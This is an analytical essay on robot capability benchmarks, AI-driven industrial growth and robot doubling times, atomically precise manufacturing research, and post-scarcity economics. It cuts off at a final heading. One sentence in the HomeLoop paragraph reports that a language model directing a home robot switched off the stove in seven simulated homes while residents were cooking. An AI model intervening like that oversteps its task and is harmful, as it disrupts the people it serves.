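In simulation, robots do much worse on realistic household chores than on standard exercises. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that they succeed in 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but in only 12% of real household tasks. The 12% is the best-known figure on household robots, and eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated set of 1,000 household activities on which the top team fully completed 12.4%. So although the report calls the tasks real, the figure doesn't measure how robots do in people's homes.

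Other simulated tests suggest that robots succeed about a third less often when conditions change. In *X2Real* (2026), the best of four general-purpose models completed 53.9% of tabletop tasks under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. The models often failed partway through a task, when it required precise contact or keeping track of what had already happened. In *ManipScope* (2026), which tested twelve models at three levels, the best score fell from 67% at the first level to 26% at the third.

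*HomeLoop* (2026) tested judgement more than dexterity. Gemma, a language model from Google, directed a robot and household devices in ten simulated homes. It succeeded on 42% of 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete, compared with 60% for the same tasks in the house used for the main test. A resident was cooking in eight of the new homes, and Gemma switched off the stove in seven of them. It had made no forbidden interventions in the main house.

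Results from real hardware are scarcer. In *Foresight*, the model π0.5 succeeded in 22% of 40 attempts to arrange objects, and SmolVLA in 65%. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 48% of 44 attempts to pick up three toys. With so few attempts, each figure could easily be off by 12 to 15 percentage points. The researchers were studying how to detect failures, so they had no need to choose tasks that would show the models at their best.

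Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, many of them for electronics and car factories. That is weak evidence that robots can act on their own, because the large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or have a human operator, according to Epoch AI.

### What buyers are getting

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from Counterpoint Research in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That is more than twice the roughly 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025. Firms' counts differ somewhat. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), while a rival firm counted 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments,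 report says*, 2026).

Most of the recent growth came from robots that greet, guide or entertain people. Agibot, the largest maker, should have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese group's theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree sells mainly to researchers, teachers and developers. Some robots do more practical work. For example, the robots that Galbot supplies to pharmacies have moved from a trial to daily use. But in factories and warehouses, humanoids are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Counterpoint.

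The main obstacle is now what robots can do, rather than their price. Binder puts Unitree's child-sized G1 at around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. If a $13,500 robot could do the job of a worker who earns $40,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about four months on a single shift. Firms would be buying such robots by the million, but most workplaces still have none.

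### Would better AI be enough?

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also run robots. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines. Existing hardware can therefore do skilled work when controlled well, and controlling it remotely is work that a person can do at a computer.

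This is close to true by definition in the strongest version of the forecast, where AI does all computer-based work. It is much less certain for the systems likely to come first. An AI could take over most accounting and programming without being able to judge distances or react in a fraction of a second, and the best agents on the Remote Labor Index still struggle with 3D models. Binder also acknowledges that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. If remote-controlled machines were as quick and deft as human hands, firms in rich countries could have staffed their warehouses with operators in poorer ones. Better AI will probably help robots a great deal, but the hardware may need to improve too.

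### The industrial explosion

If AI learns to control machines as well as people control their bodies, Davidson and Hadshar think an "industrial explosion" could follow, in which physical production grows faster and faster. They expect it to begin before robots are ready, with AI directing human manual workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time, and AI would also redesign production and coordinate large projects. Robots would then take over the manual work, including building more robots and robot factories. Very small machines might eventually replace the robots, if anyone can build them.

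By one estimate, AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best would double output, running all firms as well as the top ones would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these gains multiply to 12, which is rounded to 10 in the estimate.

These gains overlap. Top firms are productive partly because they hire and train good workers, so the second factor already includes some of the first. If it included all of the first, the total would be 6. Top firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by lowering their figure for firms. Doubling the manual workforce would also require an enormous number of people to move into it. In Epoch AI's model of automated remote work, displaced workers add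 only 26% to the amount of other work.

The number and speed of machines are a further limit on output. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast US industry could reproduce itself if labour were free. Running every plant around the clock, all week, would raise that rate about 2.3-fold, which implies that existing equipment could produce little more than twice what it does now. Tenfold output would need many more machines, or much faster ones. A doubling or tripling of output within a few years therefore seems more plausible than a tenfold rise.

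### Two estimates of the doubling time

A robot doubling time is how long robots and the factories that make them could take to double their own number. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the doubling time would be about a year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, which is far too small for a sector that makes up about a tenth of the US economy.) If all of that output became new factories, matching the existing stock would take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. It would take longer if factories took more than a year to build. The cost of human labour would also add time, but Davidson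 and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than offset that cost. They also think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of 2 to 4, to about a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would put in three times the hours, and if it were twice as productive per hour as an average worker, it would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

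That price, however, includes only a small share of the cost of a factory, which the maker might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every two years, the maker would have to recover the factory's cost in two years, so this part of each robot's cost would be five times as high. As a rough check, Davidson and Hadshar multiply the whole price by five, to $500,000, and compare it with the $480,000 a robot would earn in two years. Building new factories in weeks would also be very expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the human office work that may account for half the cost of making a robot. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

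### Does a dollar of output make a dollar of factory?

Both methods use money to measure the ability to reproduce, but much of what manufacturers sell is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories. Manufacturers' value added also excludes the steel and electricity they buy, and the mines and power stations needed to produce them would have to double too. If robots were plentiful, a robot's work would be worth less than $240,000 a year, because wages for the same work would fall.

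Some of the omissions partly offset each other. New factories would help build the next ones, and including this effect lowers the first method's figure from 2.1 years to 1.4. If a tenth of all equipment also wore out each year, the figure would rise to 1.8.

Binder's calculation avoids most of these problems by using US government data on what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, making machinery takes steel and electronics, and making steel takes ore, coal and electricity. Binder combines this with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if no human labour were needed. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

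| What the calculation includes | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night, with realistic stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

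Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year is therefore fairly reasonable as a physical limit, although their methods are crude. Two to three years is a better estimate for a society that also wants houses and cars.

The table also shows why the payback time of a single robot is a misleading guide to growth. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that repays its cost in six weeks, yet the economy takes about a year to double, because robots would make up only 1.4% of its output and factories and heavy machinery take much longer to reproduce. The cost of robots still matters more than Binder's article suggests. The article says that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would not significantly affect growth, but in his technical series this lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now.

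### Getting started

These doubling times apply to an economy already organised for rapid growth, unlike today's. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, but would have to make up about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the United States can't switch at once, because it produces too little of the machinery and metal needed to make more machinery. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, even if robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

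Denain and Rivière are more cautious about that growth because they assume that people still run the factories. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Making 10 million humanoids a year would also take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

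Billions of people do physical work. If factories made 10 million capable humanoids in 2031, doubled production every year, and each robot worked the hours of three people, the robots could be doing the work of a billion people by the end of 2036. If production doubled only every three years, roughly the recent average across all types of robot, they would reach that level in about 2040. So even on optimistic assumptions, robots would need several years to spread through physical work after becoming capable of it.

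### Mines, power and permits

Raw materials seem unlikely to stop this growth, though they could delay it. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder finds that doubling or tripling the capital needed to mine copper and similar metals would barely change the growth rate. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because a new mine often takes more than a decade to go from exploration to production. If the economy doubled every year and a mine took three years to build, companies would have to start building mines to meet eight times the current demand. They could do that only if the deposits had already been found and the permits granted.

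Energy is a tighter constraint. Binder calculates that building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. If plants ran day and night, switching entirely to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting construction delays or consumption. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation also grows slowly at first, taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

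None of these calculations includes the time needed to get permits or overcome local opposition, which has already stopped some American data centres. Binder argues that regulation would mostly move construction elsewhere, because any state or country that allowed it would become far richer. That seems right about where growth would happen, but less so about how soon. According to Denain and Rivière, a factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The fastest growth would therefore probably begin in a few places with permissive rules, and robots might remain scarce elsewhere for years.

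### Would growth keep speeding up?

Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shrink, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. From past data, they estimate that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the cost of making each robot halved. The same factories could then build twice as many, which would halve the doubling time. If the first doubling took a year and the time halved after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. Production would grow 512-fold in just over five years, if nothing else ran short.

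Long-run history gives this some support. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) points out that the human economy has, on average, grown faster as it has become larger. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, far faster than it grew in the Middle Ages. But US output per person has kept growing at about 2% a year while the economy has become many times larger, so size doesn't guarantee faster growth.

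The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better production methods could cut the minimum doubling time to between four and eight months. An economy that ran on today's solar panels could not grow that fast, because the panels take one to four years, depending on the type, to generate as much energy as it took to make them.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that AI would cause explosive growth. He argues that people's brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, so the growth since then must have come largely from better tools and culture. He sees human thinking as one of many bottlenecks, along with manufacturing and energy. Computers have overtaken people at one mental task after another for decades, but growth has not sped up. Some important technologies, such as electric motors and power lines, are already around 90% efficient, so they have little room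 to improve. Vinding therefore expects growth to continue roughly along existing trends even if AI surpasses people at every mental task.

This is a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from AI that does only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion in very preliminary estimates, in which accelerating automation raises output by only 19% by 2060. But the argument applies less to robots that can build mines, power stations and factories, because the other bottlenecks would then ease as well. Earlier computers took over a few tasks and left the rest to people, so we can learn little from their record about machines that could do everything. Binder's calculation also depends on building more motors, not on making them more efficient.

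Vinding's objection would regain much of its force if some essential physical jobs still needed people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. That would require nearly everyone to retrain for the same few jobs. Judging by current tests, these could be jobs that involve delicate contact and unfamiliar surroundings, such as repairing old buildings or caring for patients at home.

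## Could AI bring about atomically precise manufacturing?

Robot factories would still make things much as people do now, by cutting, melting and joining materials without controlling where each atom goes. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would put every atom in a specified place. Davidson and Hadshar describe APM as the final stage of an industrial explosion, when microscopic machines would eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. So far, researchers have built structures of a few atoms this way, on specially prepared silicon at very low temperatures. AI could help them progress, but a factory would need enormous numbers of far faster and more reliable tools, and much of their development happens in a laboratory rather than at a computer.

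### What Drexler proposed

The idea comes mostly from the engineer Eric Drexler. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", devices that would position molecules for precise reactions and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) recounts that Drexler expected assemblers to manufacture without pollution, extend life almost indefinitely and let people settle the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

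*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is more technical. It replaces free-roaming assemblers with a factory that fits on a desk. The factory's smallest machines are rigid, and each holds a reactive group of atoms. The machine presses this group against a chosen spot, a chemical bond forms, and the machine pulls away, leaving the atoms behind. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. Conveyors carry the resulting parts to larger machines, which join them into larger parts, and so on up to finished products, which could include more factories.

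Molecules in a liquid collide at random, so chemists usually rely on differences in reactivity to control which parts of them react. Drexler's factory would control this by positioning the molecules instead. He argues that this would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules involved would never meet. He calculates that each machine could carry out around a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer's switches.

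The factory's speed would come from the small size of its parts. Drexler's rule is that parts a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, and can therefore process a million times as much material for their weight in the same time. So if a factory of ordinary size took a year to process its own weight in materials, one with parts a million times smaller would take about half a minute. This potential speed explains much of APM's appeal to people who expect explosive growth, but achieving it depends on whether the machines work.

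### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought molecular assemblers could not work. In a 2001 article quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and that fingers to control them all would be too fat to fit around the site. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom might bond to one and not come off where the builder wanted it.

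Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) already do precise chemistry without a finger for each atom.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it weakened Drexler's case. Enzymes need water, he said, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Without water, pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

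The argument about water was the weaker of the two. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make silicon and diamond without water. In a 2004 letter reported in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water. The length of the list was a better question, and only experiments could answer it.

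The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of federal nanotechnology research, took a position between the two. It found no fundamental barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom, since researchers had already removed single hydrogen atoms from silicon, but described "a vast gulf" between these slow experiments and mass production. If the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, they would reach the size of atoms around 2046. Silicon transistors stop working before they get that small, so chipmakers might have little reason to keep shrinking them.

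Machines that built large objects would also need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council concluded that the reliability of such systems was very difficult to predict. It also concluded that there seemed to be no experiments to support a prediction, and that researchers should run some.

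### A microscope turned upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, has now published experiments of this kind. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund the company.

CBN's method adapts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp metal tip just above a surface. A tiny current flows across the gap and changes with the distance, so a computer can use it to map individual atoms. The tip can also move atoms and break bonds. But researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at its point are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something. This makes the tip a poor tool for repeatable chemistry.

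Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. Their moving probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and they scatter tall molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts both as a sharp tip for imaging the probe and as a tool for building on it. Each has three legs that attach to the surface, a rigid cage and, at the top, two carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom.

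To add a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers follow these steps:

1. They find a molecule that is standing upright, which they can tell from the image it gives.
2. They prepare a site on the probe, whose silicon has a coating of hydrogen. Pulses of voltage remove two hydrogen atoms and leave two silicon atoms ready to bond.
3. They move the molecule away from the site and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, exposing the reactive carbon.
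4. They line the molecule up with the site, set the voltage to zero, and bring the two surfaces together and apart again. Each approach goes 50 trillionths of a metre deeper than the last, less than half the length of the carbon pair.
5. When the approach is close enough, the carbon bonds to the silicon. Pulling away breaks its bond to the cage, and the loose end of the pair settles onto the other silicon atom.
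6. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to image the result.

No current flows in the fourth step, so mechanical force drives the reaction. In the first test of the method, Barrera and colleagues succeeded in removing single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials.

### What CBN has built

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add material, placing one carbon pair, putting another beside it, and then extending each pair into a four-carbon chain. The table shows how often each step succeeded when the previous structure was in place.

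| Step | Successes | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) |

They also arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed intact for days or weeks at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), the temperature of the experiment. No continuous chain was longer than four atoms.

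The evidence for what Cowie and colleagues built is good but indirect. The microscope doesn't identify elements, so they compared its images with simulated ones and checked how the tool's own images changed after each reaction. The simulated image of the four-atom chain includes a feature that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution.

CBN has also removed silicon atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues first tried the same tool on bare silicon (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026), where it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. In that tool, a germanium atom joins the carbon pair to the cage. The team replaced it with a carbon atom, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). The team used it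 to remove about ten atoms in an L shape. When one operation left an unwanted loose atom on the surface, they removed it, a simple form of error correction.

These results answer part of Smalley's case. Pressing two molecules together in a vacuum usually produced the intended reaction if the researchers had prepared the site well. Stickiness depended on the tool's design, since the germanium version usually released its carbon and the redesigned one never did. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a publication about cryonics (preserving people at low temperature after death in the hope of reviving them), concludes that the experiments give Drexler substantial support on this narrow point. That conclusion seems fair, although cryonics supporters have an interest in it because they hope similar tools will one day repair preserved bodies.

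But Smalley's list still includes only removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. His worry about crowded sites may also become relevant again as structures grow. Only one unwanted carbon structure appeared repeatedly, and it did so in the last step, possibly because the new carbon bonded to the neighbouring chain instead of its target.

All three papers are the company's own preprints, which are released before journal review. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author has worked for CBN, that patents have been filed on parts of the work, and that the underlying data are not public. Biostasis lists independent replication among the open questions. Success rates from one company's custom equipment deserve some caution until another laboratory reproduces them.

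### From eight atoms to a gram

A run of all four steps in the table would succeed about 70% of the time. This is impressive chemistry, but errors compound over longer sequences. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, a structure that took 100 steps would come out right less than 0.1% of the time. An even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake would require a per-step error rate below one in 1.4 million.

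Silicon removal succeeded in all 163 attempts, but that is too few to show that such rates are close. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would spoil 87% of 100-step structures.

With error correction, a 93% success rate could be good enough. If the builder could detect every failure and restore the site, 100 steps would take about 108 attempts. But some failures damage the structure beyond repair. If one failure in ten did, the chance of finishing 100 steps would be 47%, and the chance of finishing 1,000 would again be under 0.1%. A factory would therefore need both a way to detect mistakes and tools that rarely cause permanent damage. CBN's researchers now detect mistakes by making a new image after each approach, which would be far too slow for production.

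Even if every reaction worked perfectly, quantity would be a problem. A gram of carbon has about 5 × 10^22 atoms, or 2.5 × 10^22 pairs. Each of CBN's tools delivers one pair and is then spent. If every tool occupied a square 100 nanometres wide, which keeps their images from overlapping much, building a gram would use up all the tools on 250 square kilometres of silicon. A factory would have to reload its tools, using further reactions to attach a new carbon pair to each used tool and protect it until needed. Those reactions would have to be as reliable as the building steps.

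The speed needed for practical manufacturing is just as far away. A single machine placing a million pairs a second, the rate Drexler proposed, would take about 800 million years to build a gram. Building a gram in a day would require nearly 300 billion such machines working in parallel, each with its own supply of material and a way to stay aligned.

Self-replication matters so much to the proposal because people could hardly assemble that many machines one at a time. One machine that could copy itself would become nearly 300 billion after 38 doublings. But it would have to make all of its own parts, including motors, controls and fresh tools. CBN's tool molecule contains germanium, oxygen and iodine as well as carbon and hydrogen, but the experiments added only carbon, so a replicator would need a much larger set of reactions. Nobody has yet built a moving part this way.

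### What would cheap expertise speed up?

The May 2026 paper has nearly 50 authors, and AI that matched top practitioners at computer-based work could take over much of such a team's work, such as designing tools. Replacing one atom and shortening three legs turned an unpredictable tool into a highly selective one, and chemists could vary the cage, the legs and the atoms it delivers in many other ways. Thousands of AI chemists could work through these variations and simulate the most promising.

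Drexler argued in 2003 that molecular manufacturing needed a coordinated engineering effort rather than separate science projects. AI engineers could start designing a whole factory before most of its parts existed, but they would have to guess how reliable each reaction would be.

Simulation can't yet replace the experiments. In step five, the carbon's bond to the cage or its new bond to the silicon can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the cage was about 1% stronger (5.200 versus 5.139 electronvolts), which suggests that the new bond should break slightly more often. In practice, the bond to the cage nearly always broke, as the researchers wanted. The calculated difference was too small to predict the outcome, which also depends on how the atoms move as the surfaces separate. AI might develop better methods of calculation, but researchers would still need measurements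 to know whether to trust them.

AI could also run the microscope. Much of the work is recognising good molecules, aligning them with the site and judging whether an image has changed, all of which a person can do at a screen. Blue and colleagues suggest machine learning as one way to classify the images. An AI operator could work around the clock and would probably make decisions faster, but scanning and cooling the sample would still take time.

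Other delays have little to do with expertise. Somebody has to synthesise and purify each new tool molecule. Barrera and colleagues heat each silicon sample for several hours in an ultra-high vacuum to drive off gases, then heat it to 1,200 °C to clean it, before adding the molecules and cooling everything to 4.4 kelvin. They built part of the microscope themselves. If design, simulation and analysis took 60% of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go 2.5 times as fast. Larger gains would require many more microscopes or quicker experiments. Cheap AI labour could help with both, but only as fast as people or robots could build the equipment.

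Another route to APM might suit AI better. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid join up without anyone positioning them, and using the resulting molecular machines to build more precise ones. The National Research Council gives the example of the bacterial ribosome, whose roughly 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA can assemble themselves in a test tube. A test tube holds vast numbers of molecules, so this method provides the parallel operation that CBN's approach lacks, and more of the difficulty lies in design. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, and machines that began in water would eventually have to make materials that biology can't, so this route could still be long even if AI made it much faster.

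### Could small machines double in days?

Davidson and Hadshar expect microscopic replicators to be much faster than robot factories, partly because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats can do so in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling.

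It matters a great deal whether replicators double in weeks or in a year, because growing from a gram to a million tonnes takes 40 doublings. That would be 80 days at two days per doubling, four and a half years if replicators doubled as fast as rats do, and 40 years at one doubling a year.

Heat doesn't rule out the faster speeds. If a replicator made of carbon wasted 5 electronvolts on each atom it placed, roughly the energy of one strong bond, building a kilogram would release about 40 million joules. Spread over a day, that is around 460 watts, which a one-kilogram machine could easily shed. Over a minute, it would be nearly 700 kilowatts, so a machine that fast would have to waste far less energy on each atom.

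Biology is weaker evidence for Drexler's factories than it looks, however. Bacteria and flies take in food that is already rich in useful molecules, usually made by other organisms, whereas a replicator would need an industry to supply its purified ingredients. Living things also do their chemistry in water, while Drexler's factories would use rigid machines in a vacuum. Biology therefore shows that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly, but not that this kind of machinery can.

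A machine also isn't useful just because it can copy itself. Fruit flies turn fruit into more flies, but they can't switch to making solar panels. Davidson and Hadshar recognise this problem and suggest that replicators could receive instructions from AI, or could later stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines. But the replicators would also have to copy the extra equipment needed to do this, which would probably lengthen their doubling time. Rats don't solve the problem either, because their brains can find food but can't follow a blueprint.

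Davidson and Hadshar also support their estimate with learning curves. They calculate that sunlight could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as existed when they wrote. If the doubling time started at a year and fell with experience as they assume, then by the time there were that many robots, it would be a few days on their slowest assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their fastest. No factory could build a humanoid robot that quickly, so the doubling time must stop falling at some point, but past data can't show when.

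The analogies are also about how fast a mature technology could grow, and they don't help predict when the first replicator might exist. If researchers needed until 2060 to build one, its doubling time, whether a week or a year, would not affect the economy of the 2040s.

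## Would this amount to post-scarcity?

If robots could do most physical work, many goods would become much cheaper, even without APM. Whether that would count as post-scarcity depends on the definition. In the weakest sense, the term means that everyone has enough food, shelter, schooling and medical care. In the usual sense, it means that most goods cost so little that income hardly limits who can have them. In the strongest sense, it means that there are no economic limits, so nobody has to give up one thing to get another.

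Rich countries could probably reach the weakest version already. The United States produces about $75,000 per person a year, yet some residents still lack secure housing or medical care, so low output can't be the only obstacle. The strongest version looks impossible, because people's time would still be limited and two families still couldn't both have the same beach to themselves. The uncertainty is mostly about the version in between.

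### What Keynes got right

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. If there were no major wars and no large rise in population, he thought humanity would by then have solved, or nearly solved, its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He expected that most people would still want something to do, so he suggested sharing out the remaining work in a 15-hour week.

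Keynes based this on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above their neighbours. He expected growth to satisfy the absolute needs, but thought the relative ones might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living.

*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares the forecast with British data. The weekly hours in the table are men's annual hours divided by 52, so they allow for holidays.

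| | 1931 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1931 = 1) | 1 | 4 to 8 | A little over 5 |
| Men's paid work per week | 48 hours | 15 hours | 35 hours |
| Share of a man's waking adult life spent in paid work | 38.5% | No forecast | 22.8% |

Income reached the predicted range two decades early, despite a world war, but weekly working hours fell little more than a third of the way to the predicted 15. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931, but nearly 70% of the increase came in retirement. Crafts points out that having to save for retirement is one reason people don't work less before it.

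Britain could have afforded the 15-hour week in one sense. If everyone there had cut their hours in 2011 by the same proportion as a man going from 35 hours a week to 15, and output had fallen by that proportion too, income per person would still have been about twice its 1931 level. Economists have suggested that people kept working because new products created new wants, or to compete with their neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more blame on distribution, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since British men's hours fell by about 10% between 1981 and 2011, but workers whose pay barely rises can't easily afford to work less.

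In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, a paper named after Keynes's essay, Bibow (2024) doubts that Keynes meant a 15-hour week to be the norm by 2030, since Keynes expected people to need some work "for many ages to come". Bibow also notes that Americans work much longer hours than western Europeans, although productivity is similar. Higher output is evidently compatible with both longer and shorter working hours. Incomes have risen fivefold, yet people still feel limited by them, and another fivefold rise might not change that.

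### What would stay scarce

Suppose AI automates only computer-based work, and the price of that work falls by 99%. A household that spends $300 a week on software, advice and other digital work, and $700 on housing, care and food, would save $297 a week. Housing, care and food would then make up 99.6% of the cost of the same purchases. Even if digital work were free, the household could afford only 43% more housing, care and food. In practice it would get less, because other households would also have money to spare and would bid for the same nurses and building plots.

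Economists call a more general form of this problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A nurse can't wash twice as many patients in an hour without doing it badly. But when other jobs start to pay more, hospitals have to raise nurses' pay or lose them. Care therefore becomes more expensive relative to goods that machines make ever more efficiently, and it takes up a growing share of spending. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the same if AI can do only some essential tasks. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay outside office work rises by a third, which would benefit nurses but make their care more expensive for patients.

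Capable robots would remove much of this problem by building houses, growing food and doing some of the caring. Land, energy and minerals would then become the main limits. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts. Solar panels that turn 20% of average sunlight into electricity yield about 40 watts per square metre, so covering 1% of the world's land would supply around 60 trillion watts, three times present use. Covering 10% would supply 30 times present use, or about 73,000 watts per person, roughly eight times what an average American uses now. That would be great wealth by today's standards. But if energy use doubled every two years along with output, it would reach that level in about ten years, and the panels would compete with farms, forests and homes for space.

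APM, if it proved feasible, would ease the shortage of some minerals, because builders could replace scarce metals with carbon structures in many products. But it couldn't turn one element into another, and it would still need energy. Orbiting solar panels or reactors on Earth could supply more than panels on the ground, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At a thousand times present use, energy from such sources would add about a sixth to the heat that the Earth absorbs from the sun. That would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C, even without extra greenhouse gases. More efficient products or moving industry into space would postpone the problem.

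Location would stay scarce at every stage. A machine could copy an apartment in central Paris atom for atom, but not its location. The apartment is also partly a positional good, meaning one whose value lies in other people not having it. If there are 100 houses on a lake and everyone's income rises tenfold, the same 100 families can outbid the rest, and the houses may cost ten times as much. Prizes, famous originals and places at the most selective university work similarly. These goods serve what Keynes called relative needs, which no amount of production can satisfy for everyone.

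People's time is scarce for a related reason. Some people will want a human priest, teacher or musician even if a machine is technically better. If incomes were equal, an hour of someone else's time would cost about what you earn in an hour, however cheap everything else became. But demand for human workers may be smaller than it seems. Parents who say they would never leave a child with a robot might change their minds if it was safe, patient, available all night and almost free.

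### Amodei's compressed century

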